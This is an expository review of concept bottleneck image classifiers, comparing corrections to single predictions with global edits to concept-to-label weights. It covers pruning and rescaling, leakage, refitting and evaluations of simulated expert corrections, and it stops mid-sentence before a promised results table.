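# Editing a Model's Concept Layer Versus Correcting Single Predictions: What Human Feedback Can Fix

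## Models that predict through named concepts, and two ways to correct them

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that works in two stages. The first stage turns an input, usually a photograph, into a list of numbers, one for each concept on a fixed list such as "wing colour" or "bone spur". The second stage computes the label using only those numbers. People can read the list, so they can correct the model by hand in two ways. They can change a concept's value for one input, or they can change the weights that turn concept values into labels for all inputs.

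In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built a concept bottleneck model for ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. The model labelled a photograph of a kitchen strainer "poke bonnet", a kind of hat. Its value for the concept "a hat" was 2.70, on a scale where 0 is the concept's average over the training images and 1 is one standard deviation above it. When they set that value to 0, the label changed to "strainer". This edit did not change the model, so it would probably mislabel a similar photograph again.

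The error was in the value of "a hat", but someone could instead have left that value alone and reduced the weight by which it counts towards "poke bonnet". A large enough reduction would stop the model from calling the strainer a bonnet. The model would also miss many real poke bonnets, because being a hat is strong evidence that something is a bonnet, and the original weight correctly reflected that.

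The same model also mistook a grasshopper for a cricket, even though the concept values for the picture looked correct. Oikarinen and colleagues raised the weight from "a green color" to "grasshopper" and lowered the weight from "a green color" to "cricket" by the same amount. That change applies to every image the model classifies afterward.

A local intervention replaces a concept's predicted value for one input and changes only that input's prediction, while a global edit changes the weights that link concepts to labels and can change the prediction for any input. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on these models, similarly separates two underlying faults: a model can detect concepts badly, or it can reason badly from concepts it has detected correctly. In the survey's example of bad detection, a model calls a living room a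 bedroom because it gives "bed" a value of 0.8 when there is no bed, and a user fixes this by entering 0.0. Neither a local intervention nor a global edit repairs the detector, so one that finds hats in strainers will keep making that mistake. Everything below the concept layer is still mostly a black box, as Oikarinen and colleagues say of their own model.

A global edit can look like a correction to a single prediction when it is demonstrated on one image. In an example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the model labels an image "barbershop" because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although no such sign is visible. The correction sets one number to zero. That number appears to belong to the model's text-side description of the class, not its description of the image. If so, leaving it at zero would be a global edit, because the model would no longer use the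 sign as evidence for "barbershop" in any image.

### From labelled concepts to post-hoc models

In 2009, researchers were already recognising faces and identifying animals by first predicting human-chosen attributes, but neural networks that go straight from pixels to label later became more accurate than these methods. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One of their models grades the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays by first predicting 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. Another identifies 200 bird species through 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. They resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match human annotations. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can then overwrite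 that value and get a new grade.

Koh and colleagues caution that such an intervention changes the model's value for a concept and does not show what would happen if someone changed the concept in the world. In their example, swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it. A model can still use swelling to predict arthritis, and correcting the value for swelling can still improve the prediction.

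Annotation takes the most work, because each training image needs a label for every concept, and few collections outside research have them. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by adding the concept layer to a network that has already been trained. The later sections test their claim about global edits, so the construction is worth following step by step.

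The method starts with a frozen network f that turns an image x into a vector f(x) of d numbers, its internal representation. The network might be an image classifier without its last layer. Each concept is then assigned a direction in that space. For "stripes", 50 images with stripes and 50 without are run through f, and a linear classifier (a support vector machine) is fitted to separate the two groups. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface, and the vector perpendicular to it, c_i, points from "no stripes" towards "stripes". These images need not come from the task's own data. The 170 concepts for general photographs came from Broden, an existing collection with concept annotations, and the eight for skin lesions came from a separate dermatology collection.

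A second way of getting directions needs no concept images. CLIP is a model that maps pictures and written descriptions into one shared space. If f is CLIP's image encoder, the direction for "stripes" is the vector that CLIP's text encoder produces for that word. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the words from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. For each class, they looked up what it has, what it is, what it is part of, what it is made of and what properties it has. They warn that CLIP is less reliable on specialised concepts, such as the "blue whitish veils" dermatologists look for in a lesion.

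With the directions fixed, the value of concept i for image x is a projection:

f_i(x) = ⟨f(x), c_i⟩ / ||c_i||²

The numerator is the inner product of the representation with the concept direction, and the denominator is the squared length of that direction. In two dimensions, if f(x) = (3, 4) and c_i = (2, 0), the inner product is 6 and the squared length is 4, so the value is 1.5. This means the representation extends 1.5 lengths of c_i along the concept's direction. A negative value means it extends in the opposite direction. These values are not probabilities, which matters when someone wants to replace one by hand with a "correct" value.

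The last step is a linear layer from concept values to labels. Each class's score is the sum of its weights times the concept values, plus a constant, and the scores are then converted to class probabilities. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit the weights w to labelled images of the task, adding a penalty proportional to α||w||₁ + (1 − α)||w||₂², where ||w||₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ||w||₂² is the sum of their squares. They set α to 0.99, so nearly all of the penalty falls on the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. The remaining nonzero weights are few enough for a person to read through and edit any that look odd.

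Sometimes the concepts are too few or too coarse for the task. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the original network was right 70.1% of the time and the concept version 52.0%. A hybrid version keeps the finished concept layer and its weights fixed, fits a second linear layer directly from the representation f(x) to the label, and adds the two scores. This residual path brought accuracy on CIFAR-100 back to 68.0%, but the prediction no longer passes through the concepts alone. Koh and colleagues had already noted that with a side channel from input to label, nobody can intervene on a single concept in isolation. Global edits have a similar problem, because information about a deleted concept can still reach the label through the residual path.

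Even without a residual path, a direction may not represent the concept it is named after. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) describe how this can happen. When directions are learned from a separate set of concept images, those images may differ so much from the task's images that the directions stop tracking the concepts. The researchers suggest training a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart, since the easier that is, the more error one should expect in the concept values. When a vision-language model supplies the labels, it can make systematic mistakes, such as always assigning "sky" and "clouds" together. High accuracy doesn't rule out either problem. They show that even models with random, meaningless directions can reach competitive accuracy, because enough random projections preserve most of the information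 in the representation. If a user deletes "dog" from a model, how much of the dog concept this removes therefore depends on how the direction was found.

Still, the design has spread quickly. Knab and colleagues' survey includes two papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025. The design has also moved beyond images. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) is a language model whose users can suppress or amplify concepts while it generates text, without retraining it.

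### Faults that show up only somewhere else

The faults that global edits are meant to repair mostly come from the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define spurious correlations as "misleading heuristics that work for most training examples but do not always hold". If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, then grass is good evidence for "cow", and a model that relies on it will do well on any test photographs where cows also usually stand on grass. Swelling in the arthritis example differs from grass only in that it accompanies the disease wherever the model is used. A concept is spurious if its link to the label breaks when the model moves to its target domain, the data on which people want it to work. Such a change in the data is called a distribution shift.

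The tests repeatedly use two image collections. One of them, *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022), sorts photographs from the annotated collection Visual Genome into 12,868 sets across 410 classes. It groups them by what else is in the picture, so "cat with sink" and "cat with fence" are separate sets. An experimenter can train a model on tables with dogs, a training set that Yuksekgonul and colleagues write as table(dog), and test it on tables without them.

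Sagawa and colleagues made the other collection, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, while in the test set each kind of bird is split equally between the two backgrounds. A network they trained in the ordinary way reached an average accuracy of 97.3%, with the four combinations of bird and background weighted as in training. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination where it did worst, was 60.0%.

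The two set-ups differ in whether the training set contains counterexamples that a correction can use. Waterbirds has a few, since 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the table(dog) case, every training picture of a table contains a dog, so reweighting the pictures cannot produce a table without one. The information that dogs are irrelevant has to come from images of the target domain or from a person who knows what a table is.

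### Why edit globally, and with what data

Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted global edits because an intervention changes the model's behaviour on only one sample. If the model has learned an unintended cue, editing how it uses concepts can improve it more generally. They knew of no earlier work on concept bottleneck models that explained how to make such edits, and they wanted to use human input to reduce computation and remove assumptions about access to data. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) also criticise local interventions because they leave the flaw in the model's reasoning, so the error comes back on new samples.

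How much an edit saves depends on what it doesn't need, and people often conflate three conditions. An edit may need no target-domain data, so the editor can make it without images from the place where the model will be used. It may need no training data, which helps when the original images are private or lost. It may also need no retraining, meaning that nobody fits weights to data after the edit.

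A method can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. Enouen and Galhotra have an expert mark concepts for removal. They then score each training image for the marked concepts, give more weight to images that break the unwanted pattern, add altered copies of others, and retrain the model. This requires no images from the target domain, but it does require the training set and another round of training. Oikarinen and colleagues edit weights by hand without retraining, but they advise checking each edit on a validation set because its effect on other predictions is hard to foresee. Fine-tuning on images from the target domain requires no original training images, but it fails the other two conditions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use it as a benchmark and call it an oracle because it uses information that a user editing the model would lack.

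They claim all three for their own edits. A person sets a suspect concept's weight to zero and may then enlarge the remaining weights to compensate. The edit requires no retraining, and they write that they "do not need any data from either the training or target domains" to make it.

This description is accurate, but it covers only the edit itself. Building the model took labelled training images for the last layer, plus either concept images or a text encoder trained on a great many captions. The edit also needs someone who can tell which concept is spurious. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge may be unrealistic to assume, so they tested whether users could pick the concepts themselves. Outside an experiment, an editor with no images from the target domain can make the change but cannot measure whether it helped.

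## What each correction does to the model's output

In most concept bottleneck models the last layer is linear, so anyone can work out by hand what a correction does to the output. Let c_j(x) now stand for the value of concept j on image x, and u_j for that concept's direction in the network's representation. A class with weights w_1, w_2 and so on, and a constant b, gets the score

s(x) = w_1 c_1(x) + w_2 c_2(x) + … + b

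and the model picks the class with the highest score.

A local intervention puts a new value c'_j in place of c_j(x). The other terms stay as they were, so the score changes by

w_j (c'_j − c_j(x))

for that one image. Each class moves according to its own weight on concept j. In the strainer example, every class lost 2.70 times its weight on hats, and "poke bonnet" lost enough for "strainer" to overtake it.

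Pruning sets w_j to zero and leaves the concept values alone. The score then changes by

−w_j c_j(x)

on every image the model will ever classify. The change is large where the concept is strongly present and zero where its value is zero. Where the value is negative, pruning a positive weight raises the score.

The first formula also shows why entering a concept's true value cannot repair a faulty weight. Suppose a model has learned to count dogs as evidence for "table", and it labels a photograph of a dog on a bed "table". The model's value for "dog" is already correct, so c'_j equals c_j(x), the bracket is zero, and the score doesn't change. A user could force the right label by entering a false value for "dog", but they would have to do so for every such picture.

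Pruning a concept for all classes has the same effect as setting its value to zero on every image. In Oikarinen and colleagues' model, zero is the concept's average value over the training images. In a post-hoc model, zero means that the representation has no component along u_j, and the average value may differ from zero. If the average value of "dog" is 0.4 and its weight for "table" is 2.0, pruning lowers the average image's score for "table" by 0.8. Pruning then lowers the scores for "table" in general, in addition to removing evidence about dogs.

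### Rescaling the weights that remain

Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second step because pruning a heavy weight leaves one class with much less total weight than the others. They multiply each remaining weight of the class by the same factor:

new w_i = w_i × (1 + ||w_pruned||₁ / ||w_kept||₁)

Here ||w_pruned||₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the removed weights, and ||w_kept||₁ is the same sum for the remaining weights. The new total is ||w_kept||₁ + ||w_pruned||₁, which equals the class's total before the edit. For simplicity, the paper considers only positive weights.

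Take a class "table" with the weights dog 2.0, flat top 1.5 and legs 0.5, and let the strongest rival class score 2.5 on every image. Once someone prunes "dog", the kept weights add up to 2.0. The pruned weight was also 2.0, so the factor is 1 + 2.0/2.0 = 2. Flat top goes to 3.0 and legs to 1.0. The scores for "table" on five images are then:

| Image | Concept values (dog, flat top, legs) | Before | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled |
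| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table with a dog | 1, 1, 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Table without a dog | 0, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Table without a dog, negative dog value | −0.5, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Bed without a dog | 0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| Bed with a dog on it | 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 3.75 | 1.75 | 3.5 |

The model answers "table" whenever the score is above 2.5. Pruning alone corrects the prediction for the bed with a dog on it, but not for either of the dogless tables. For the first table, the dog term was already zero. For the second, pruning removes a penalty of 1.0, but flat top and legs together still contribute only 2.0. Rescaling corrects the predictions for both tables, but it also causes the model to misclassify both beds as tables. The model had originally classified the empty bed correctly, and pruning had corrected the other.

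Doubling the kept weights while the rival's score stays at 2.5 halves the evidence required. Flat top and legs used to need a joint contribution of 2.5, and now 1.25 in the old weights is enough. Rescaling therefore favours the edited class as a whole, whether or not a dog had anything to do with the error. The boost also grows with the weight of the pruned concept. If "dog" had weighed 6.0, the kept weights would have been multiplied by 4. If negative weights keep their size while the positive ones double, evidence against the class counts half as much relative to evidence for it.

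Testing only on tables cannot separate this boost from the benefit of ignoring dogs. If someone left the dog weight unchanged and added 2.0 to the constant b, the two dogless tables would score 4.0 and 3.0 and pass. A fair test also has to measure the effect on pictures of the other classes. This matters when interpreting the results of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, whose rescaled edits gained about three times as much as pruning alone.

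### When pruning helps and when it fails

Without rescaling, pruning a positive weight can help on two kinds of images: those of other classes that contain the concept, and those of the edited class where the concept's value is negative. In both cases, the remaining concepts must also be good enough to determine the label. Enouen and Galhotra identify two ways this can fail. The remaining concepts may partly encode the deleted one, or the model may have relied so heavily on the deleted concept that it performs badly without it.

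The first failure comes from the geometry of a post-hoc model. Suppose "table" also has a weight of 0.8 on "fur", all directions have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between "fur" and "dog" is 0.6. "Flat top" and "legs" are at right angles to "dog". If the representation moves one unit towards "dog", the score for "table" rises by 2.0 through "dog" and by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 through "fur". Pruning "dog" removes only the 2.0, so a dog still pushes the model towards "table". Rescaling then multiplies every kept weight by 1 + 2.0/2.8, or about 1.7, which increases the remaining effect from 0.48 to 0.82.

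The second failure comes from the last layer's training. If every training picture of a table contains a dog, the dog concept alone separates tables from most other things, and the penalty on absolute weights discourages adding "flat top" for a small further gain. Pruning "dog" then leaves weights that are too small or missing. If "dog" was the only positive weight, the kept total is zero and the rescaling formula divides by zero.

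Pruning also leaves the residual path's weights unchanged, so any component of them along the dog direction still affects the output as before. For this reason, Yuksekgonul and colleagues expected edits to improve the hybrid model less.

### Leakage

The fur example assumes that "fur" and "dog" are related in meaning, but information can also pass through unrelated concepts. Researchers call it leakage when a concept's value carries information beyond the concept it is named after. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) traced leakage to the use of "soft" values, which represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, instead of a plain yes or no.

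One experiment tested a deliberately absurd case using images of handwritten digits. One network learned two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a second network then learned to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept values. The second network's images contained no 4s or 5s, so the true answer to both concepts was always "no". It should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The value for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, and that distance differs systematically between, say, 1s and 8s. Both concept values correlated with the main axis along which the images vary (−0.72 and −0.67), and position on that axis alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

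The first network finished training before the odd-even task was introduced, so leakage can occur even when the concept layer hasn't been tuned to the task. Leakage can also occur in a post-hoc model, because the last layer can use any information the concept values carry.

When a needed concept is missing from the list, the model can encode it in the units for the other concepts. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent quantities and labeled each example by whether at least two were positive. They gave the model concept units for only two of the three and trained both stages together. The model reached an AUC of 0.999. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) An ordinary network given the true yes-or-no values of the two concepts reached 0.875. Each of the two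 units also predicted the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75. A user who wanted to delete the third concept could not do so directly, because it is not on the list.

Two obvious remedies failed. An extra, unnamed unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and making the concept values uncorrelated did not make them independent. In these models, the second stage's apparent reliance on each concept also did not match the rule that generated the labels, which is a problem for anyone who uses a weight table to decide what to prune.

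Leakage can even make a correct local intervention harmful. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true values don't distinguish them. But the first stage may give cats slightly more fur than tail and dogs slightly more tail than fur, and the second stage can learn to compare the two. Suppose a cat gets fur 0.92 and tail 0.88, a dog gets the reverse, and the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog" is 50 × (fur − tail). That gives +2 for the cat and −2 for the dog. If a user sees that the dog has fur and changes its fur value to 1, the difference becomes 50 × (1 − 0.92) = +4, and the model calls the dog a cat. A global edit that prunes "tail" also fails, because the model then calls both animals cats.

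Havasi and colleagues give two reasons why models that leak outperform models that accept only yes or no. The concept list may be incomplete, or the first stage may predict each concept separately and so miss the fact that some combinations, such as fur with scales, never occur. They measure the first problem with a completeness score,

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. C is the share of the available information about the label y that the concepts c contain. At C = 1 the image x adds nothing once the concepts are known. Their remedy is to pass on only yes-or-no values, to predict the concepts one after another so that each can depend on the earlier ones, and to add a few unnamed yes-or-no units for what the list leaves out. This protects local interventions. For a global edit, though, the unnamed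 units are a side route much like the residual path, and a deleted concept may survive in them.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the label, and argues that some leakage about the label is necessary because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. The experiment used bird data with only 22 of the annotated concepts, and the model had 500 unnamed units alongside them. Training added a penalty for wrong labels when every named concept had its true value. The resulting model was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a model built to prevent leakage, and it still improved when someone corrected its concepts. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for a class were also in the leak-free model's top five, compared with 2.0 when it was trained without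 the extra penalty.

I find this convincing for local interventions only within what the experiment tested, where correcting a concept adds true information and the 500 other units do not interfere.

 Deletion asks for the opposite, that information should disappear, and 500 unnamed units give it plenty of places to remain.

A simple test for leakage is to scramble the concepts and see whether accuracy drops. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies it to Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free design by shuffling the scores that tie images to concept names. If a model used the meaning of its concepts, its accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% with ten classes and 1% with a hundred. The label-free model leaked strongly, because its last layer can extract class information from the continuous values regardless of their names. Linear layers are good at this. In a simulation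 in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), a linear fit explained 94% of the variation in a class score by exploiting leakage between two concept scores.

### The linearity problem

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point to a structural reason why names can matter so little. In many recent models, post-hoc ones included, the step from representation to concepts is linear and so is the step from concepts to labels. If W_c is the matrix for the first step and W_f the matrix for the second, the class scores are

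W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x)

where W is just the product of the two matrices. The model is then an ordinary linear classifier on the network's representation, and the concept layer is one way of writing it down.

They trained such models on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with useless concept lists, including one of random letter strings and one of Roman law terms. Accuracy stayed above 85% with both, in line with what Schmalwasser and colleagues found for random directions. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proposes counting the concepts a model effectively uses to limit leakage.

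The product W_f W_c can express fewer linear classifiers when the list of concepts is short, which is probably part of why the post-hoc model with 170 concepts lost 18 points on CIFAR-100. If the concept directions span the whole representation, then for any linear classifier there is a W_f that reproduces it, so the choice of concepts doesn't limit the model.

A long concept list also makes the model harder to edit because the weights may not be unique. Suppose the value of "dog" is always the average of "fur" and "snout". A model with weight 2 on "dog" and none on the other two gives the same scores as a model with weight 1 on "fur" and 1 on "snout". The total absolute weight is 2 in both, so that part of the penalty doesn't favor either model. Although no accuracy test could distinguish the two models before the edit, pruning "dog" removes all the evidence from these concepts in the first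 model and changes nothing in the second.

Tapli and colleagues' fix is to insert a ReLU, a non-linear step that replaces negative numbers with zero, between two linear layers in the part of the model that computes the concepts, so that the matrices no longer multiply into one. With random words as concepts, accuracy on ImageNet100 then dropped by roughly 25 points, so the choice of concepts now mattered. Accuracy was still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so the fix reduces the problem without removing it. The non-linear concept model is also less accurate than a plain linear classifier on the same representation. It reached 82.3%, or 85.5% when it also learned to imitate the linear classifier, compared with 91.3% for the linear classifier itself. Tapli and colleagues add that the imitating models still need testing for leakage.

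### Deleting a concept and fitting the weights again

Pruning a concept leaves the other weights at sizes that suited the old model. An alternative is to delete the concept and refit the rest. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, worked out when refitting helps. By removal they mean refitting without the feature, not setting its weight to zero.

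The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Each example has d core features z, and the target is an exact linear function of them, y = θᵀz. The spurious feature is also an exact linear function of them, s = βᵀz, so it adds no information to z. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the fitting procedure picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The full model uses z and s, and the core model uses z alone.

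One training example shows the mechanism. Let θ = (2, 2) and β = (1, α), and let the example be z = (1, 0), which gives s = 1 and y = 2 but no information about the second feature. The core model fits it with weights (2, 0), whose squares sum to 4. The full model can fit it with smaller weights, (1, 0) on z and 1 on s, whose squares sum to 2. Since s = z_1 + αz_2, the full model in effect predicts 2z_1 + αz_2, while the core model predicts 2z_1. The truth is 2z_1 + 2z_2. For any α between 0 and 4, the full model's effective weight on z_2 is closer to the true value, so removing the spurious feature makes the model worse.

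In general, let ŵ be the full model's weight on s, and let A describe how much the test data vary in the directions that the training data did not cover. The full model's error minus the core model's error is then

ŵ² βᵀAβ − 2ŵ βᵀAθ

When this is negative, removing the spurious feature increases the model's error. This happens if the feature and the target are related in the same way in the unseen directions as in the seen ones, and ŵ is not too large. Removal can therefore help one group of test cases and hurt another. Khani and Liang prove that, except in trivial cases, no condition on θ and β alone can guarantee an improvement. They also prove that a balanced dataset, in which the spurious feature and the target are independent, cannot guarantee one.

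Removing one spurious feature can increase a model's reliance on another. In one example, a model puts a weight of 2/3 on each of two spurious features, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1. Similarly, deleting "dog" from a concept model could increase the weight on "leash".

Experiments with neural networks, where the assumptions no longer hold, gave similar results. The task on celebrity photographs was to detect lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature and 1,000 labelled examples. Removing the earrings feature lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings and no lipstick, and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both.

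The theorem is only limited evidence against global edits, because it assumes that s = βᵀz still holds at test time, and a user who deletes "dog" usually expects the link between dogs and tables to break. Khani and Liang also show that if the spurious feature can take any value in its range regardless of z, the core model always has the lower worst-case error. The theorem also requires a shortage of training examples, which a last layer fitted to tens of thousands of images through 170 concepts does not have. The warning applies most directly to small training sets, and the gap between the two models shrank in Khani and Liang's experiments as they added data.

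In the one-example case, pruning s from the full model leaves the weights (1, 0), which predict 1 for the training example when the right answer is 2. Rescaling multiplies them by 1 + 1/1 = 2 and gives (2, 0), the same weights as the refitted core model. Rescaling doesn't always match refitting, though. In another of Khani and Liang's examples, with two training cases, the full model has the weights 2/3 and −1/3 on the two core features that the data cover, and the refitted model has 1 and 0. No single multiplier turns the first pair into the second, because rescaling keeps the proportions between the remaining weights, while refitting can change them.

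### Approximating the refitted model

Refitting a whole concept bottleneck model can take hours. In *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) estimate the result with influence functions, a statistical tool for predicting how fitted parameters would change if the training data changed slightly. The method starts at the old parameters, measures the slope and curvature of the new training loss there, and uses them to jump to where the minimum should be. If the loss is (w − 3)² and the old weight is 1, the slope is −4 and the curvature is 2, so the weight moves by 4/2 = 2 to the minimum at 3. If the loss isn't a parabola, the jump lands only near the minimum.

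To delete a set of concepts M, they first update the network g that predicts concepts:

new g = g − H_g⁻¹ × (sum of the slopes of the concept loss, over all training images and all concepts not in M)

H_g is the matrix of curvatures. The deletion makes the network smaller, and an influence function cannot compare models of different sizes, so they keep the deleted concepts' places and fill them with zeros. They prove that for a linear last layer this gives the same outputs as a model without those places. The second step updates the last layer f in the same way:

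new f = f − H_f⁻¹ × (sum of the slopes of the label loss, over all training images, using the new g)

A neural network's loss is not shaped like a bowl, so its curvature matrix may have no usable inverse. The matrix is therefore replaced with an approximation that always has one and is faster to compute.

Both sums run over the full training set, so the method needs every training image with its concept labels and class label, but nothing from the target domain. It avoids training from scratch but still fits the weights to data, so it meets only one of the three conditions that Yuksekgonul and colleagues claim pruning meets. Unlike pruning or a local intervention, the same calculation can also update the concept detector itself if annotators find wrong concept labels in the training set. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to adding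 new training examples.

Hu and colleagues' update closely approximates retraining the model from scratch. After they deleted one of the arthritis model's ten concepts, the updated model had an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.840, compared with 0.845 for the retrained model. The update took 2.4 minutes, and retraining took 259. After they deleted ten concepts from the bird model, the updated model scored 0.779 and the retrained model 0.781. The update took 0.6 minutes, and retraining took 87.

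However, they chose the deleted concepts at random, so these figures measure how well the method imitates retraining, not whether retraining would have repaired a fault. If every table in the training set appears with a dog, a model retrained without the concept "dog" can fit the data just as well through "fur" or "leash", and a faithful approximation of that model will do the same.

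## Correcting single predictions: simulated experts and real people

To measure how much local interventions help, researchers need corrections for thousands of images, and most have taken them from a dataset's annotations instead of asking people. These tests measure what an expert who never makes mistakes could achieve, as long as the annotations don't reveal the label.

### The original tests on knees and birds

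Koh and colleagues gave their arthritis and bird models an oracle, a program that looked up the true value of a concept for any test image. The arthritis model predicts a severity grade from 0 to 3. Before any correction, its root-mean-square error (roughly, the typical distance from the true grade) was between 0.418 and 0.435, depending on how it was trained, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the arthritis model's error to about 0.3. The researchers used separate validation images to choose the order of corrections, starting with the concepts that improved the predicted grade most when corrected alone.

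Before any corrections, the bird model's error rate was 19.9% to 24.3%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. The oracle corrected attributes in groups, so one query about wing colour set every wing-colour unit. Koh and colleagues show the improvement only as a curve. It was substantial but required correcting several groups, probably because the researchers picked them at random and many were irrelevant to the bird in the picture.

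The gain from corrections also depended on how the model was built and trained. In one version of the arthritis model, the second stage learned from true concept values, and in the others it learned from the first stage's predictions. The version trained on true values did slightly worse than the others without corrections, but best once the oracle had replaced all ten concepts, because the replacements resembled its training data. In a version trained mainly to get the grade right, with little weight on predicting the concepts, replacing the predicted concepts with true values slightly increased the error. Corrections also helped less when the second stage was a single linear layer than when it was a small three-layer network, although the two were about equally accurate without corrections. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference, which may matter for post-hoc models because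 their last layer is also linear.

The oracle's corrections used information that no expert could read off the image. For the birds, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled black-winged. When the oracle corrected a visible part, it supplied the value for the true species. A birder looking at the photograph would usually enter the same value, but not for a young bird or a female whose plumage differs.

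For the knee annotations, radiologists recorded eight of the ten concepts only for people who reached a certain grade of arthritis in at least one knee at some point, and the researchers filled in zeros for everyone else. A zero from the oracle could therefore mean only that nobody had ever graded the patient's knees as arthritic.

Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic. They also think that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but write that showing this would take careful human studies.

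### Corrections that contain the answer

Some newer tests use the correct label to make the correction. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replace the list of concept values with written captions. A vision-language model describes each image, a filter removes class names, and a text classifier predicts the label from the description alone. To test what they call human intervention, the researchers took test images from the 20 classes with the most errors and inserted the top-ranked phrase for each image's true class into its caption. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers, from 62.3% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds.

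Cagliyan and colleagues describe no human participants, and anyone following this procedure would already have to know the class. The phrase also favours that class by construction, because they rank phrases by how far deleting each one lowers a class's score. The procedure includes no check that the picture shows what the phrase describes. The result is good evidence that the classifier responds to its own key phrases, but it doesn't measure how many errors a person could fix by correcting captions.

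The results in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* are harder to judge. The paper's model compares two lists of concept values, one computed from the image and one from the name of each class. For every test image, the researchers took each concept labelled as present and raised its value in the image's list by half of a typical high value for that model. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. The edits corrected 41% of the errors and made 2.7% of the correct predictions wrong, a net gain of 2,660 correct predictions out of 50,000. On bird images, accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%.

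As a control, they shuffled which concepts the labels referred to while keeping the number of labels per image the same. Accuracy was then 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on birds. Raising arbitrary concepts therefore doesn't help, and on birds it greatly lowers accuracy.

The control cannot show where the right concepts came from. The labels came from an object detector that finds things described in words, and for each training image, the researchers asked it only about concepts that a language model had listed for the image's true class. If they labelled the test images in the same way, then every concept they raised was on the correct class's list, and shuffling the labels removed this hint about the class along with the information about the picture. Another of their experiments suggests that the hint raises accuracy considerably. They removed from the ImageNet model's image-side list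 every concept that the detector had not been asked about, and accuracy rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, nearly as much as with the intervention. They warn that this analysis depends on annotation information. A better control would ask the detector about the concepts listed for the class that the model had wrongly predicted, and raise whichever ones it found.

Making the increase four times as large lowered ImageNet accuracy to 77.26%. Replacing all the predicted values with yes-or-no labels, the edit closest to what Koh and colleagues did, lowered it to 49.41%. The researchers attribute this drop to losing the differences in strength between concepts and to the many concepts the detector misses.

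### Imperfect experts and incomplete lists

Such causes are hard to tell apart on real photographs. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, surveyed 123 papers on these models and found that 72 used the same bird collection, whose annotations are noisy and incomplete. They instead generated pictures of cartoon robots that belong to one of two types according to a rule about their body parts. Because they wrote the rule and generated the pictures, they knew which concepts mattered and the correct value of each.

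They compared three sources of corrections. One always gave the true value, one simulated an expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept, and one was a language model that looked at the picture. They also varied the concept list. One list contained the concepts in the rule. An incomplete one named only the six foot shapes seen in training, out of ten in the test set. For a third, CLIP labelled the concepts automatically, and the model was Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free design. An ordinary network reached 88% on the task. The concept model's accuracy depended on how many uncertain concepts each source corrected per robot:

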